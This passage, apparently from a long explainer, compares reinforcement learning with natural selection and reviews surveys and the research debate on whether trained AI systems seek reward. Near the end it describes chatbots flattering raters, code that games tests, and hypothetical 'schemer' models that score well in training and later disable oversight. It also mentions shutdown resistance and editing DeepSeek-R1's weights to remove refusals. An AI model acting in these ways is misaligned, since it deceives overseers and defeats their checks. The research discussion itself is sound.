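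The same equation can describe one AI system if p is the probability of an action and r is the action's reward. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this a population-policy equivalence. A single policy that chooses action A 10% of the time takes the place of a population in which 10% of individuals are type A.

Whether training follows the equation depends on the method. The earlier reinforcement learning example used the ordinary policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how far the logits move. The *natural* policy gradient measures it by how much the action probabilities change. For a softmax policy, each natural step multiplies each action's probability by e^(step size × value of the action), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, as *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) sets out.

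That is the formula for one generation of selection, with e^(step size × value) in place of fitness. Suppose action A earns a reward of 1, action B earns 0, and the step size is about 0.095. Then A's "fitness" is 1.1 and B's is 1.0. A natural policy gradient step raises the probability of A from 10% to 10.9%, just as one generation of selection raised the share of type A in the earlier population of 1,000. As the steps get smaller, the changes approach those of the replicator equation.

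*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the ordinary policy gradient contains an extra factor of p, which slows down rare actions. The table gives the initial speed at which the better of two actions gains probability, in percentage points per unit of training time, again with rewards of 1 and 0.

| Probability of the better action | Replicator equation | Ordinary policy gradient |
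|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 |

A larger step size cannot remove the difference, because the ratio between the columns grows from 2 to about 50 as the action becomes rarer. Hennes and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which a player wins by matching an opponent's coin. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. When the opponent switches, a player trained with the ordinary gradient has almost stopped choosing tails and is slow to resume. To address this, the researchers changed one line of the method so that it behaved more like the replicator equation.

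The exact match between reinforcement learning and selection therefore holds only under several conditions:

- Training uses the natural policy gradient.
- Each action has its own logit in each situation. In a neural network, all the actions depend on shared weights, so making one answer more likely can also affect others.
- Training uses the true average value of each action. Most systems have only an estimate. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds that PPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning, takes the form of the replicator equation in continuous time, but matches it exactly only if the estimates are correct.
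- The steps are very small. (The multiplication formula for natural steps does not need this, but the replicator equation does.)

The equation also covers only half of evolution, because it describes how existing types spread or disappear but has no term for mutation. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model in which reinforcement learning worked in much the same way, by sorting behaviours the model already had.

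The researchers started with a small Google model and trained it on examples from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Every question was multiple-choice and labelled A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. Afterwards, the model replied as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning using only questions labelled A, and rewarded correct answers. The model then replied as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B, even though the two sets contained the same questions.

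The model could still answer. Training had favoured the character who did well on label A, which also made her refusals more common. Barzdukas and colleagues put the two characters in the model on purpose, and they warn that natural failures may not look like this one. Their experiment is still good evidence that reinforcement learning *can* work by sorting variants inside a single model, as selection does.

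Their mathematical analysis, which uses the ordinary gradient, also shows a difference from selection. If two behaviours earn the same top reward, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead. Under the replicator equation, two equally fit types would keep the same ratio.

### Mutation without a population

Random mutation and a computed gradient also differ less sharply than they seem to. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a simple kind of *neuroevolution*, or training a network by mutating its weights. Their procedure adds a small random number to each weight of a single network and recalculates the loss. It keeps the mutation if the loss has not risen, and otherwise keeps it with a probability that falls as the increase in loss gets larger.

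The earlier loss, (w − 3)², shows why this works. Start at w = 0, and suppose each mutation either adds or subtracts 0.01. Adding 0.01 lowers the loss, so the rule always accepts it. Subtracting 0.01 raises the loss by 0.0601, and with its strictness set at 1, the rule accepts it with probability e^(−0.0601), or about 94%. Moves towards 3 therefore happen slightly more often than moves away. The average movement per trial is about 0.00029, close to the 0.0003 that Whitelam and colleagues' formula predicts. With mutations of 0.1, the match is much worse: the average is 0.023 and the formula gives 0.03.

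The researchers proved that when the mutations are extremely small, the network follows gradient descent with random noise added. Averaged over many independent runs, the noise cancels out and leaves plain gradient descent. If the training process rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the network still moves downhill on average, but the steepness of the slope no longer affects how far it moves. They checked the result on a network with 90 weights and a deeper one with 7,489, which both learned to reproduce a simple wave. Single runs strayed to either side of the gradient descent path, but the averages stayed close to it.

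This weakens the objection that selection relies on guesses while training relies on calculation, because filtering small random changes can lead in the same direction as a calculation, though much more slowly. In the example, a network with mutations of 0.01 would need more than 2,000 trials to move as far as gradient descent moved in its first step.

The result also concerns a process much simpler than natural selection. It involves one network, and each mutant either replaces its parent or is discarded. Whitelam and colleagues note that the process needs no population, and that the match does not extend to more elaborate schemes, in which networks exchange information or mutations change their structure. The result does not affect the other differences in the table.

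### When to speak of an agent

Many biologists talk about the termite's design, though they know nobody designed it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends this way of talking. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* recounts his comparison of a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, the similar-looking basilica in Barcelona by Antoni Gaudí. Although no termite planned the mound in advance, as Gaudí planned his basilica, Dennett still considers the mound a case of design, produced by a process that had no designer.

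Dennett uses "design stance" in a different sense from Kampourakis. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* interprets Dennett's use as deliberate shorthand for a long history of mutation and selection, so it does not imply a maker. Forbidding such language may do harm. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* reports the argument that people can easily see functions in living things, and may conclude that biologists deny design because they cannot explain it.

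A trained model falls between the basilica and the mound, because people planned its training but not its weights. The comparison may also overstate the foresight of human designers. *Decoupling Design* criticises Dennett for crediting them with the foresight he denies to nature. AI development somewhat supports that criticism, because developers often learn what a method does by trying it and testing the result.

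Describing something as an agent goes further than describing it as designed. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha examines what he calls agential thinking. The standard kind treats an evolved organism as an agent with a goal, such as survival. Another treats selection itself as the agent, as when people say that Mother Nature chooses the best traits. Okasha thinks the first kind can be appropriate if the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its parts and behaviour serve the same overall goal.

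Biologists and philosophers disagree about how much this language helps. The biologist Gardner (2019) argues that people solve logical problems far more easily when the problems are about agents with goals, and that biologists who think this way are more likely to notice interesting patterns. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called this habit "Darwinian paranoia". According to Walter Veit's *Agential thinking*, Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith had given neither good examples nor a developed argument. Veit thinks that the habit's dangers are real and that philosophers have neglected them.

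Okasha's condition is a useful test for trained models. Saying that a model which books flights "wants the cheapest fare" is justified if it predicts what the model does in new situations, such as trying a second website when the first one fails. The description adds nothing if the model only repeats a fixed series of steps. The model that replied as Alice or Bob before reinforcement learning would fail the test, because no single goal would predict its behaviour. It might answer or refuse a question depending on which name came up.

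Treating *training* as an agent is harder to justify. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critique of the evolution analogy, objects that evolution has no goals, so anyone who compares it to a loss function has to imagine a goal for it. Training has a loss or a reward written into its code, but it does not look ahead. "Training wanted the model to be polite" is acceptable as shorthand for "polite answers scored higher". It becomes a mistake when the speaker expects training to avoid a habit because it will cause trouble later.

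The shorthand carries a further risk that "Mother Nature" does not, because the people who train models do have intentions. A listener may assume that the company intended whatever training rewarded, even the flattery that raters happened to like. It takes longer to say that the developers wanted honesty and that flattery scored higher, but this attributes to them only the goal they had.

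## What the public believes about how AI systems are trained

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults how AI systems learn to write. A third answered that programmers wrote down rules. The design stance predicts this mistake of assuming that somebody wrote every detail of what a chatbot does. Slightly more people chose a better answer. The pollsters did not ask about the other errors we would expect from the comparison with natural selection.

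### Who wrote the chatbot's words

The pollsters weighted their sample to match the American population, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. About 30% of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one. The education researcher Punya Mishra analysed the public dataset in *How do people think AI works?* and found that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, but far fewer knew how they do it.

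| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How do AI systems learn to write? | They read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What happens when someone asks a question? | The AI looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | It guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
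| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | A person in the background writes the answer | 6% |

Two of the answers about learning to write, the programmers' rules and the typed-in answers, attribute what the chatbot says to people. Together they drew 56%, which seems to support the prediction about design, but both are partly true. Companies write guidelines for their chatbots and pay people to write example answers for the later stages of training. Someone who has heard about either practice could have a fairly good reason for picking the wrong answer.

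Older people tended to choose the answer about programmers, while Generation Z did best. This suggests a simpler explanation than a general habit of seeing design in things, which would not obviously make adults of different ages answer differently. Older people have spent more of their lives with software that somebody wrote line by line, so they may just be assuming that a chatbot works the same way. But young people may also know more about AI. The pollsters did not ask about evolution, so the survey cannot show whether the same people misunderstand it.

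Choosing the best answer doesn't require understanding training either. Someone could agree that a chatbot "read" huge amounts of text while picturing a student who reads a library and remembers it. At least 11% of the sample must have had an idea like this, because 39% chose reading and only 28% then chose word prediction. None of the answers included the repeated adjustment of the model's numbers, and none of the questions were about whether a chatbot has goals.

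### Looking up the answer

Two-thirds of the sample thought that the chatbot's answer existed in a database or a script before anyone asked the question. None of the four predicted errors covers this belief, because they all concern why a chatbot behaves as it does rather than where its words are stored.

If everyone had guessed among the four answers, about 25% would have picked word prediction, which is within the margin of error of the actual 28%. But respondents were not all guessing, since so few chose the person in the background. Many people seem to picture a database, perhaps because they already use search engines. That picture is less wrong than it used to be, because many chatbots can now search the web or a company's files and add what they find to the text the model works from. The model still composes the answer, though, and can get it wrong even when that text includes the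 right page.

Using chatbots does not seem to correct this belief. Among regular users, 44% chose the database and 27% chose word prediction, almost the same as in the whole sample. However, frequent users did better on how AI systems learn to write. They may have learned this from news about where AI companies get their text, since ordinary conversations with a chatbot don't reveal how it was trained.

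Mishra worries that people who believe a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will trust those answers too much. Only 51% of the sample knew that chatbots can make things up. The database belief also leaves out the optimization that happens in training. A user who thinks a chatbot looked up its praise for a poor business plan may suspect that the database is out of date, but has no reason to suspect that training favoured flattery.

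The survey is now more than a year old, and more Americans have started using chatbots since. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29% named chatbots and only 3% named search engines. So people may describe a chatbot as if it were a search engine without thinking of search engines as AI. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. These people already have an agent in mind when they explain what an AI system does, but Pew did not ask them how they thought such a machine would get its aims.

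### Watching a robot learn

Survey respondents can choose only from answers that a pollster has thought of. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) instead showed people robots at several stages of reinforcement learning and asked them to describe the robots in their own words.

The researchers began by interviewing nine people, five of them students who had come across reinforcement learning before. Each watched a small figure learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes in the ice. The researchers asked what was going on in "the brain of the agent" and sorted the replies into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. One person thought the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the reward did not include safety. The researchers treat this as a goal the person projected onto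 the agent. That judgement may be too harsh, because an agent that falls through the ice doesn't reach the exit, so training would have favoured safe routes anyway.

The researchers worried that the human-like figure and the word "brain" had encouraged human-like answers. For the main study, they recruited 34 people online and showed them two simulated robots. One moved around a room on an eight-by-eight grid. It earned rewards for cleaning up dirt and reaching the exit, and had to avoid breaking vases. The other robot was an arm that pushed a box of medicine across a table to a patient. Each person watched three clips of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training. After every clip, they answered an open question on each of the four themes, which gave 816 responses in total.

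People readily attributed goals to the robots, such as finding the dirt or pushing the box quickly. But they had already read a description of each robot's task and rewards, and the researchers asked them, "What goals do you think the robot has in this video?", so it would have been odd to leave the goals out. Some people said that the robot had no goal in mind or made no decisions. Others wrote "I see no evidence of learning here", although the researchers had introduced the robot as a learner. These denials are more informative than the attributed goals, because people had to resist the wording of the question to make them.

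In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) re-examined these responses for misunderstandings. They concluded that when a robot was exploring, trying moves whose results it had not yet learned, observers often mistook this for randomness, lack of a goal or a failure to learn. Observers also overlooked gradual improvement. One attributed a success to an accidental movement. Others thought the robot had its priorities wrong, for example that it cared so much about avoiding furniture that it got stuck.

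This is direct evidence of under-detection. In the survey, one can only infer from people's answers that they overlooked an optimizer. Here an optimizer was certainly at work, the researchers had a record of the robot's rising rewards, and people who were looking for learning said there was none.

The method that trained the cleaning robot helps to explain why they missed it. In Q-learning, the robot keeps an estimate of the reward that will follow from each move in each place. After a move, it corrects the estimate by a fraction of this error:

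error = reward + 0.95 × best estimate at the new place − old estimate

The 2026 paper's own simulation of the task starts every estimate at zero, sets the fraction to a tenth, and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit. If we ignore the dirt and the vases, the estimate for the last move rises to 0.1 when the robot first stumbles on the exit, and the estimates for all the earlier moves stay at zero. If the robot takes the same route again, the estimate for the last move rises to 0.19 and the one before it rises to 0.0095. With each successful trip, the effect of the reward reaches one move further back. The shortest route between opposite corners of the grid takes 14 moves, so the estimate for the first move would not change until the fourteenth success. Until then, someone watching the robot set off would see no improvement, although it had learned something on every trip. People have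 similar trouble noticing natural selection, because each generation changes so little.

Some of the observers' remarks were more accurate than the reanalysis allows. One wrote of a robot, "It's not really making decisions, just kinda doing stuff until something works". This describes trial and error quite well but omits the next step, in which whatever worked becomes more likely. Exploration also usually involves some random moves, so an observer who notices randomness is right about that, and is wrong only in concluding that the robot cannot be learning.

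The clips may have misled people. The researchers made them by saving copies of each robot during training and filming what the copies did. The cleaning robot made 500 attempts between saved copies, and viewers saw none of those attempts. A person who said the robot learned nothing during an early clip may have been right.

The observers as a group did notice at least some of the learning. Their average percentage ratings of how well each robot had learned its task rose from clip to clip and reflected which robot was improving faster at each stage. Remarks that a robot lacked knowledge had almost disappeared by the last clips. The study shows that people can fail to see an optimizer they have just read about, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many would, because the sample was small and three-quarters male, and one researcher sorted most of the responses.

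Only eight responses mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning. Others had the right idea without using either term, writing that the robot learned from "positive and negative feedback". Most people did not use the terms of reinforcement learning, even after a short introduction to it. They explained the robots with the words they would use for a person learning a task, such as "practice" and "remembering".

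Hilpert's group proposes to make learning visible with a signal called Insight, which is the average size of the robot's last five errors. In the example above, the first arrival at the exit produces an error of 1 after a run of zeros, so the signal jumps to 0.2 even though the robot's next trip will look much like the last. In simulations, the signal faded as the robot mastered the task. The researchers want it to resemble a person's "Aha!" moment because people understand such moments easily, but the 2026 simulations did not involve human observers. A robot that appears to have an "Aha!" moment might persuade people that it is learning but also that it had a sudden realisation, so they would go from overlooking its learning to reading too much into it.

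### Whether people think a machine wants reward

People who watched the robots mostly described the robots' goals in terms of the task. They said the robot wanted to clean up the dirt, which is what its developers wanted. In the published examples, no one said it wanted reward, though an older experiment came closer to producing that answer.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 Oregon State University students who were not computer science majors and had never taken an AI course. The students watched a program play a simple war game in which it gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for harming its friends. The program had trained on 30,000 games. At each of 14 decisions, students predicted which target it would attack and then saw what it did. Some also saw bars showing how many points of each kind the program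 estimated it would get from each possible attack, and some saw maps of the parts of the scene that affected those estimates.

Afterwards, 46 students wrote that the program aimed to maximise its score, and 36 of them had seen the bars. If the four groups were about equal in size, nearly six in ten of the students who saw the bars wrote this, compared with one in six of the others.

Anderson and colleagues rightly scored this as correct, although it resembles the predicted error of placing the training objective inside the product. The program's developers built it to forecast the future score for every available attack and choose the attack with the highest total. A language model trained by reinforcement learning need not contain any such forecast, so saying that "it is trying to get a high score" would go beyond the evidence. A study would have to show people both kinds of system to find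 out whether they overgeneralise.

The bars also helped students find a flaw in the program. It predicted heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking enemies, apparently because it had learned while still making exploratory moves. All eight students who noticed this had seen the bars. One wrote that the program seemed "afraid" of what the next map might contain. Although the student used a human term, they had detected an effect of training that the developers had not intended.

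People seem to make the opposite mistake when they give out the rewards themselves. In research that Hilpert and colleagues cite, the psychologist Mark Ho and colleagues found that people use rewards as messages, as if the learner would work out what they meant. Suppose a teacher gives a robot a point each time it steps back onto a path, meaning "yes, that way". The robot can earn more by repeatedly stepping off the path and back on than by following it to the end. Ho's group found that people's feedback created loops that a learner could exploit. In that setting, these teachers would have taught better if they had assumed that the learner would pursue reward for its own sake.

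National surveys provide little evidence about whether people think AI systems have goals. The nearest is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents judged whether AI could already do various things. The pollsters counted deceiving humans and acting to prevent its own shutdown as things it could already do. Just under half of respondents were right about deception, and fewer were right about shutdown. People who expected these abilities within two or three years, or weren't sure, were also counted as wrong, so a wrong answer doesn't mean that someone thinks a machine could never have aims.

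The same poll found that 64% of people thought "systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways" was a good reason not to develop AI as capable as human experts. The figure was 72% among those who knew most about current AI and 56% among those who knew least. But people had just read a description of such AI as able to "independently pursue complex goals". Their answers show that they disliked the prospect, but not whether they would have expected training to produce goals if nobody had mentioned them.

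### A filter over a neutral core

People who know that companies train their chatbots in stages may mistakenly think that the first stage produces a neutral model and that the later stages add a removable layer of politeness and refusals. The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, treats this as one of six folk theories, by which he means informal explanations that people use to make sense of a technology. He stresses that researchers and policymakers hold these theories too.

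| Folk theory | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| It only predicts the next word | The first stage of training teaches it to do this | Later training and added tools change what the system can do |
| It gives the average of the internet | Training favours likely text | Different prompts and settings bring out very different answers |
| It copies its training data | Models sometimes repeat passages word for word | Most answers combine patterns from many sources |
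| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Chatting does not change the model's numbers | The product may save conversations and supply them again later |
| Fine-tuning is a removable filter | Some products do add separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | It does many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill at a task is different from having beliefs or wants |

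Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. It does not create a separate layer that someone could remove. Lin adds that the model was never neutral, because the text it first learned from had its own slants and omissions.

The folk theory looks a little like essentialism, because people who hold it assume that training changes only the surface of an AI system and leaves its inner nature alone. They may also simply be drawing on what they know about spam filters and parental controls, which are added to an existing system and can be removed.

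Lin uses DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, to show how filters and fine-tuning differ. In the company's app, separate software interrupts or overwrites answers on topics such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Removing that software would not remove all the censorship, because training also made the model likely to refuse or give the official line. The company published the model's weights, so outside groups could change them. Some trained the model further on factual answers to the questions it had refused. Others found the weights most closely connected with censorship and edited them. Both reported far fewer refusals, with most of the model's other abilities intact.

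Lin concludes that the censorship was a substantial part of the model but could be partly edited. The example supports the folk theory more than he suggests, because "removable" is roughly right for some refusals, if the person removing them has the weights and the skill. But it is a mistake to expect that nothing else will change, or that what remains will be free of anyone's influence.

Lin calls the belief common but gives no figures. He also looked for the six misconceptions in the AI policies of publishers and psychology associations, and found examples of all but this one. The policies say little about fine-tuning, so the lack of examples does not show that the belief is rare.

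### Whether human-like wording matters

Many critics blame mistakes about AI on the way people write about it. If articles say that a chatbot "thinks" or "decides", readers may come to believe that it does. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with two versions of the same articles.

The researchers chose three articles about language models and three about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films. They edited each set into two versions, one with human-like wording and one without. Where one version of an article states that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", the other has "the mechanisms behind them". Each of the 718 people in the main comparison read seven or eight pages and answered questions before and after. A further 97 read unedited articles warning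 of catastrophic risks from AI. Both totals exclude people who did badly on a reading test.

The questions covered 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans will lose control of it and whether it will replace teachers and doctors. For 12 of them, the results favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and the result on whether AI will match human teachers was inconclusive. People who read the warnings had a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society afterwards and less confidence in safety testing. So a single session of reading can change people's views, but what the articles said seems to have mattered more than whether they used words like "think".

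Before and after reading, people also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot. There was weak evidence that the articles' wording did not affect how human-like these descriptions were. The warnings did seem to make people's own language more human-like. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but they report a Bayes factor of only 2.67, meaning that the data fit an effect 2.67 times as well as no effect. This is slightly lower than a Bayes factor they call weak a few lines later.

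These results count against the idea that a few human-like verbs quickly change what people think about AI policy. They fit Kampourakis's view that purpose wording does little harm by itself, but they do not test it, because participants were not asked how a system came to behave as it does or what it would do next. Someone who read the sentence about thinking and deciding might have become more confident that a chatbot has intentions without changing their mind about who should pay when it gives a customer the wrong opening hours. Participants had read and heard about AI for years before the experiment, and eight pages of careful prose may be too little to undo that influence. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that the effect of wording builds up slowly.

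### Errors that these studies did not measure

The predicted error about need, the belief that a chatbot became polite because users needed it to be, does not appear in any of this research, but that may only be because people had no chance to make it. The Searchlight questions were about how chatbots learn to write and where their answers come from, and a person who thinks in terms of need would have had to choose among rules, databases and reading. In the robot studies, people already knew which results would earn a reward, so they did not have to invent a reason for the robot's behaviour.

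Dismissal is harder to judge. Lin quotes many slogans that play down what language models can do, such as "glorified autocomplete", so some people do talk this way in public. In the predicted form of dismissal, people go further and conclude from the simplicity of the training that a model cannot have aims. That argument would start from the best answer in the Searchlight survey, that a chatbot guesses the next word from patterns. The 28% who chose this answer may include both people who understood training well and people who meant that there is nothing more to know.

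Bryson Gillette's poll has a similar limitation. Many respondents recognised that AI cannot experience genuine emotions, but a machine does not need emotions to have a goal in the relevant sense. A chess program has no feelings about losing, but it responds to each of its opponent's moves with one that makes winning more likely.

The table sets the four predicted errors beside the closest evidence, with a question that would test each one more directly.

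| Predicted error | Closest evidence | A question that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Need | None | Did the chatbot become polite because users needed it to, or because polite answers scored higher? |
| A designer of every detail | 33% chose rules written by programmers | If a chatbot is rude, must somebody have changed its instructions? |
| The training objective placed inside the product | 46 of 124 students said a game program aimed to maximise its score, correctly | Would a model trained with rewards try to get them in a situation where no one gives any? |
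| Dismissal | Public slogans, and observers who saw exploration as aimless | Can a system that learned by predicting words ever pursue a goal? |

Specialists would not all agree on the answers to the last two questions, so researchers could use them to find out what people believe but not to score the responses. Such questions also pose a problem for people who think that chatbots look up their answers in a database. They may never have supposed that training gave chatbots any habits, and will have to make up an explanation on the spot. Researchers should first ask where the chatbot's answers come from, and then compare people who believe in a database with people who know that the model composes its own text. If only the second group attributes politeness to need, the habits of thought that lead people to misunderstand evolution may affect their ideas about training only after they have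 learned that training takes place.

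## What specialists believe about reward and goals

Someone who says that a chatbot "wants reward" may never have heard how reinforcement learning works. Specialists know how a reward changes a model's parameters, but they still disagree about whether the trained system will seek reward. They disagree partly about what the words mean and partly about what training produces, and there is now some evidence on the second question.

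### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward changes a policy but does not necessarily become the policy's goal. He published the essay on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. Most people would call the button press a reward, which makes it sound like something the robot would enjoy. Turner suggests the name "cognition-updater", because the press only changes the robot's network. Training strengthens the processing that led to the success, such as recognising a can and picking it up. If none of that processing concerned the button, the robot has no interest in the button for training to strengthen.

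If the robot later worked out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would. Its training has taught it ways to deal with rubbish, and pressing the button would only make it more likely to press the button again. A robot that cared about getting rubbish into bins might even avoid the button, much as someone who loves their dog might refuse a drug that would make them stop caring about it.

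Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. This makes his claim testable in principle. Someone could leave the robot alone with a can and an unguarded button and see which it goes for.

An obvious objection is that training selects policies for high reward, so it should produce policies whose goal is reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Hubinger's maze with the red doors illustrates the same point, and both Turner and Hubinger's group cite evolution in support.

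He accepts that reward can become a goal. Some people care about pleasure for its own sake, and he expects very capable AI systems to have a secondary interest in reward. In 2023 he added a note that the essay is about methods such as the policy gradient, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan ahead with a model of the world.

Turner also accuses his own field of confusing the two ideas. In an appendix he quotes several well-known works, including a survey of reinforcement learning in which the agent's job is to find a policy that maximises some long-run measure of reinforcement. He thinks many such statements express a false belief, not just loose wording. He says he held this belief himself, despite having written his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning.

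### What the textbook sentences describe

Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, replied that the sentences Turner quoted are correct. He argued that an "agent" whose job is to find a policy must be the training algorithm, or at least include it. The algorithm's purpose is to find policies that earn high reward, and researchers would replace an algorithm that didn't.

The two also disagreed about a paper on animal learning, which suggests that an animal's goal might be to get as much reward as possible over time. Filan took "rewards" to mean things the animal values, such as food and mates, which makes the suggestion close to true by definition. Turner took the word to mean a signal that drives learning in the brain, and thought animals were unlikely to pursue that signal.

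Richard Ngo, who also works on AI safety, avoids this confusion by separating the algorithm's target from the policy's. The algorithm targets reward in the sense that it adjusts the policy in whatever direction raises reward. The resulting policy may seek reward, something else or nothing.

The standard reinforcement learning textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, shows how easily the learner and the trained policy can be confused. In a passage quoted in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), the book describes an agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This reasonably describes the learner, meaning the algorithm and the policy together during training. It may be false of the policy alone once developers have finished training it and put it in a product where it receives no reward.

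Abel and colleagues make a different complaint, that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. The lack of one helps to explain this ambiguity, because a student has to work out from context whether "agent" means the learner or the policy.

Abel and colleagues' criticism of reward concerns the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal can be well thought of as maximising the total of a single number received over time. The hypothesis is about what designers can express, and it is true only of goals that meet five conditions, four of them from the standard theory of rational choice. One condition requires a definite ranking of every pair of outcomes. Someone who cannot say how a walk on the beach compares with breakfast does not meet it, so no reward of this kind could fully capture what they want. Abel and colleagues do not reject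 the hypothesis, but they want researchers to know what they give up when they write a goal as a reward.

| Claim | What it is about | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Training tends to raise reward | The algorithm | Widely accepted, though training can fail |
| Any goal can be written as a reward | What designers can express | True only under five conditions |
| The trained policy seeks reward | The finished system | Disputed |

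Ngo's distinction resolves most of the argument about textbooks, because the quoted sentences mostly describe the algorithm. It does not show what a trained policy will seek.

### Whether aiming at reward pays

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gave the main argument for expecting policies that seek reward. He wrote that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever will lead to reward tends to outperform trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour the first policy over time. The two would score equally only if the reward matched the task perfectly, which is rare. For example, if raters like flattery, a chatbot that aims at high ratings will flatter them whenever it helps, while one that aims to be useful will sometimes tell them something unwelcome and get lower ratings.

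Under the natural policy gradient, a small advantage in score could have a large effect over many training steps. Suppose a model acts like the rating-seeker in 1% of conversations and like the useful assistant in the rest, and the rating-seeker scores 0.05 more on average. With a step size of 1, each step multiplies the rating-seeker's odds by e^0.05, or about 1.05. After about 92 steps, the model acts like the rating-seeker half the time.

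Steven Byrnes thought the order of events could prevent this. Early in training, reward and task completion may go together so closely that the system comes to want the completed task. By the time it understands that the two can differ, it may steer away from experiences that would change what it wants. Christiano objected that this requires the reward to match the task almost perfectly. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found Byrnes's account plausible if reward and task differ greatly in a few rare situations, such as when the system could seize control of the reward, but less plausible if they differ slightly everywhere.

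Finnveden's distinction seems right. A trainer can lock away the robot's button but not a rater's liking for flattery, which may affect the score in thousands of conversations. But a chatbot that flatters out of habit earns the same extra points as one that flatters in order to score. Christiano's argument therefore shows that training will favour flattery, but not that it will favour wanting reward. Aiming for reward has a real advantage only when the reward differs from the task in many unrelated ways, because that one aim can then replace a long list of habits.

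Wei Dai described another way a system might come to seek reward. If a curious system can see its reward as a number, it may notice that its own behaviour affects the number and consider whether to try to increase it. Even if it decides not to, training may favour a slightly altered version that decides to try. Quintin Pope replied that the training algorithm cannot do this, because it cannot favour a decision that the system never makes. The same limit applies to any untried action, although a system that makes some of its choices at random could eventually make that decision by chance.

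A policy's design also affects whether it can pursue reward at all. If a network without memory is trained to choose between two levers and only the left one is rewarded, it will keep pulling the left lever after training ends, even if the reward moves to the right one. The same training method can produce a network whose choices follow the reward, if the network receives a record of its recent choices and rewards and the rewarded lever changes from time to time during training. This network can learn to switch levers after a few failures, with no further change to its weights. A language model is more like this second network because it receives the whole conversation as input.

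### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, which puts several possible motives into one framework. The model describes a sequence of causes and effects:

1. An AI system contains many *cognitive patterns*, or pieces of processing that influence its actions. One might look for signs of a user's approval, and another might check code for errors.
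2. During training, these patterns lead to actions, and the actions have results, such as a passed test or a high rating.
3. Training uses the results to give some patterns more influence and others less.
4. Developers release the system, and the patterns that still have influence drive what it does.

To predict a system's motives, a researcher asks which patterns lead to actions that help those same patterns keep their influence until release. Three kinds would do well:

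- *Fitness-seekers* aim at keeping their influence, or at something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something else in the long run, and score well now because influence will help them get it later.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower aims that happened to score well, such as passing tests and agreeing with the user.

Christiano's reward-aiming policy is a fitness-seeker. A chatbot that flatters out of habit is closer to a kludge.

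A system that is learning to write software might receive a reward when its code passes a set of tests. Sometimes it can pass by writing code that recognises the tests, without solving the problem.

| Motive | In training | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Passes the tests, and cheats when that pays | Looks for new ways to get reward, including ones that nobody foresaw |
| Schemer | The same | May disable oversight or try to influence how later systems are trained |
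| Kludge | The same | Repeats the tricks that used to work, but is unlikely to invent very different ones |

If all three act in exactly the same way during training, they earn the same rewards, and further training of the same kind cannot separate them. Selection removes motives that score badly, but when several score equally well, which one the system ends up with depends on other things, such as which patterns it had at the start and which are easier to learn.

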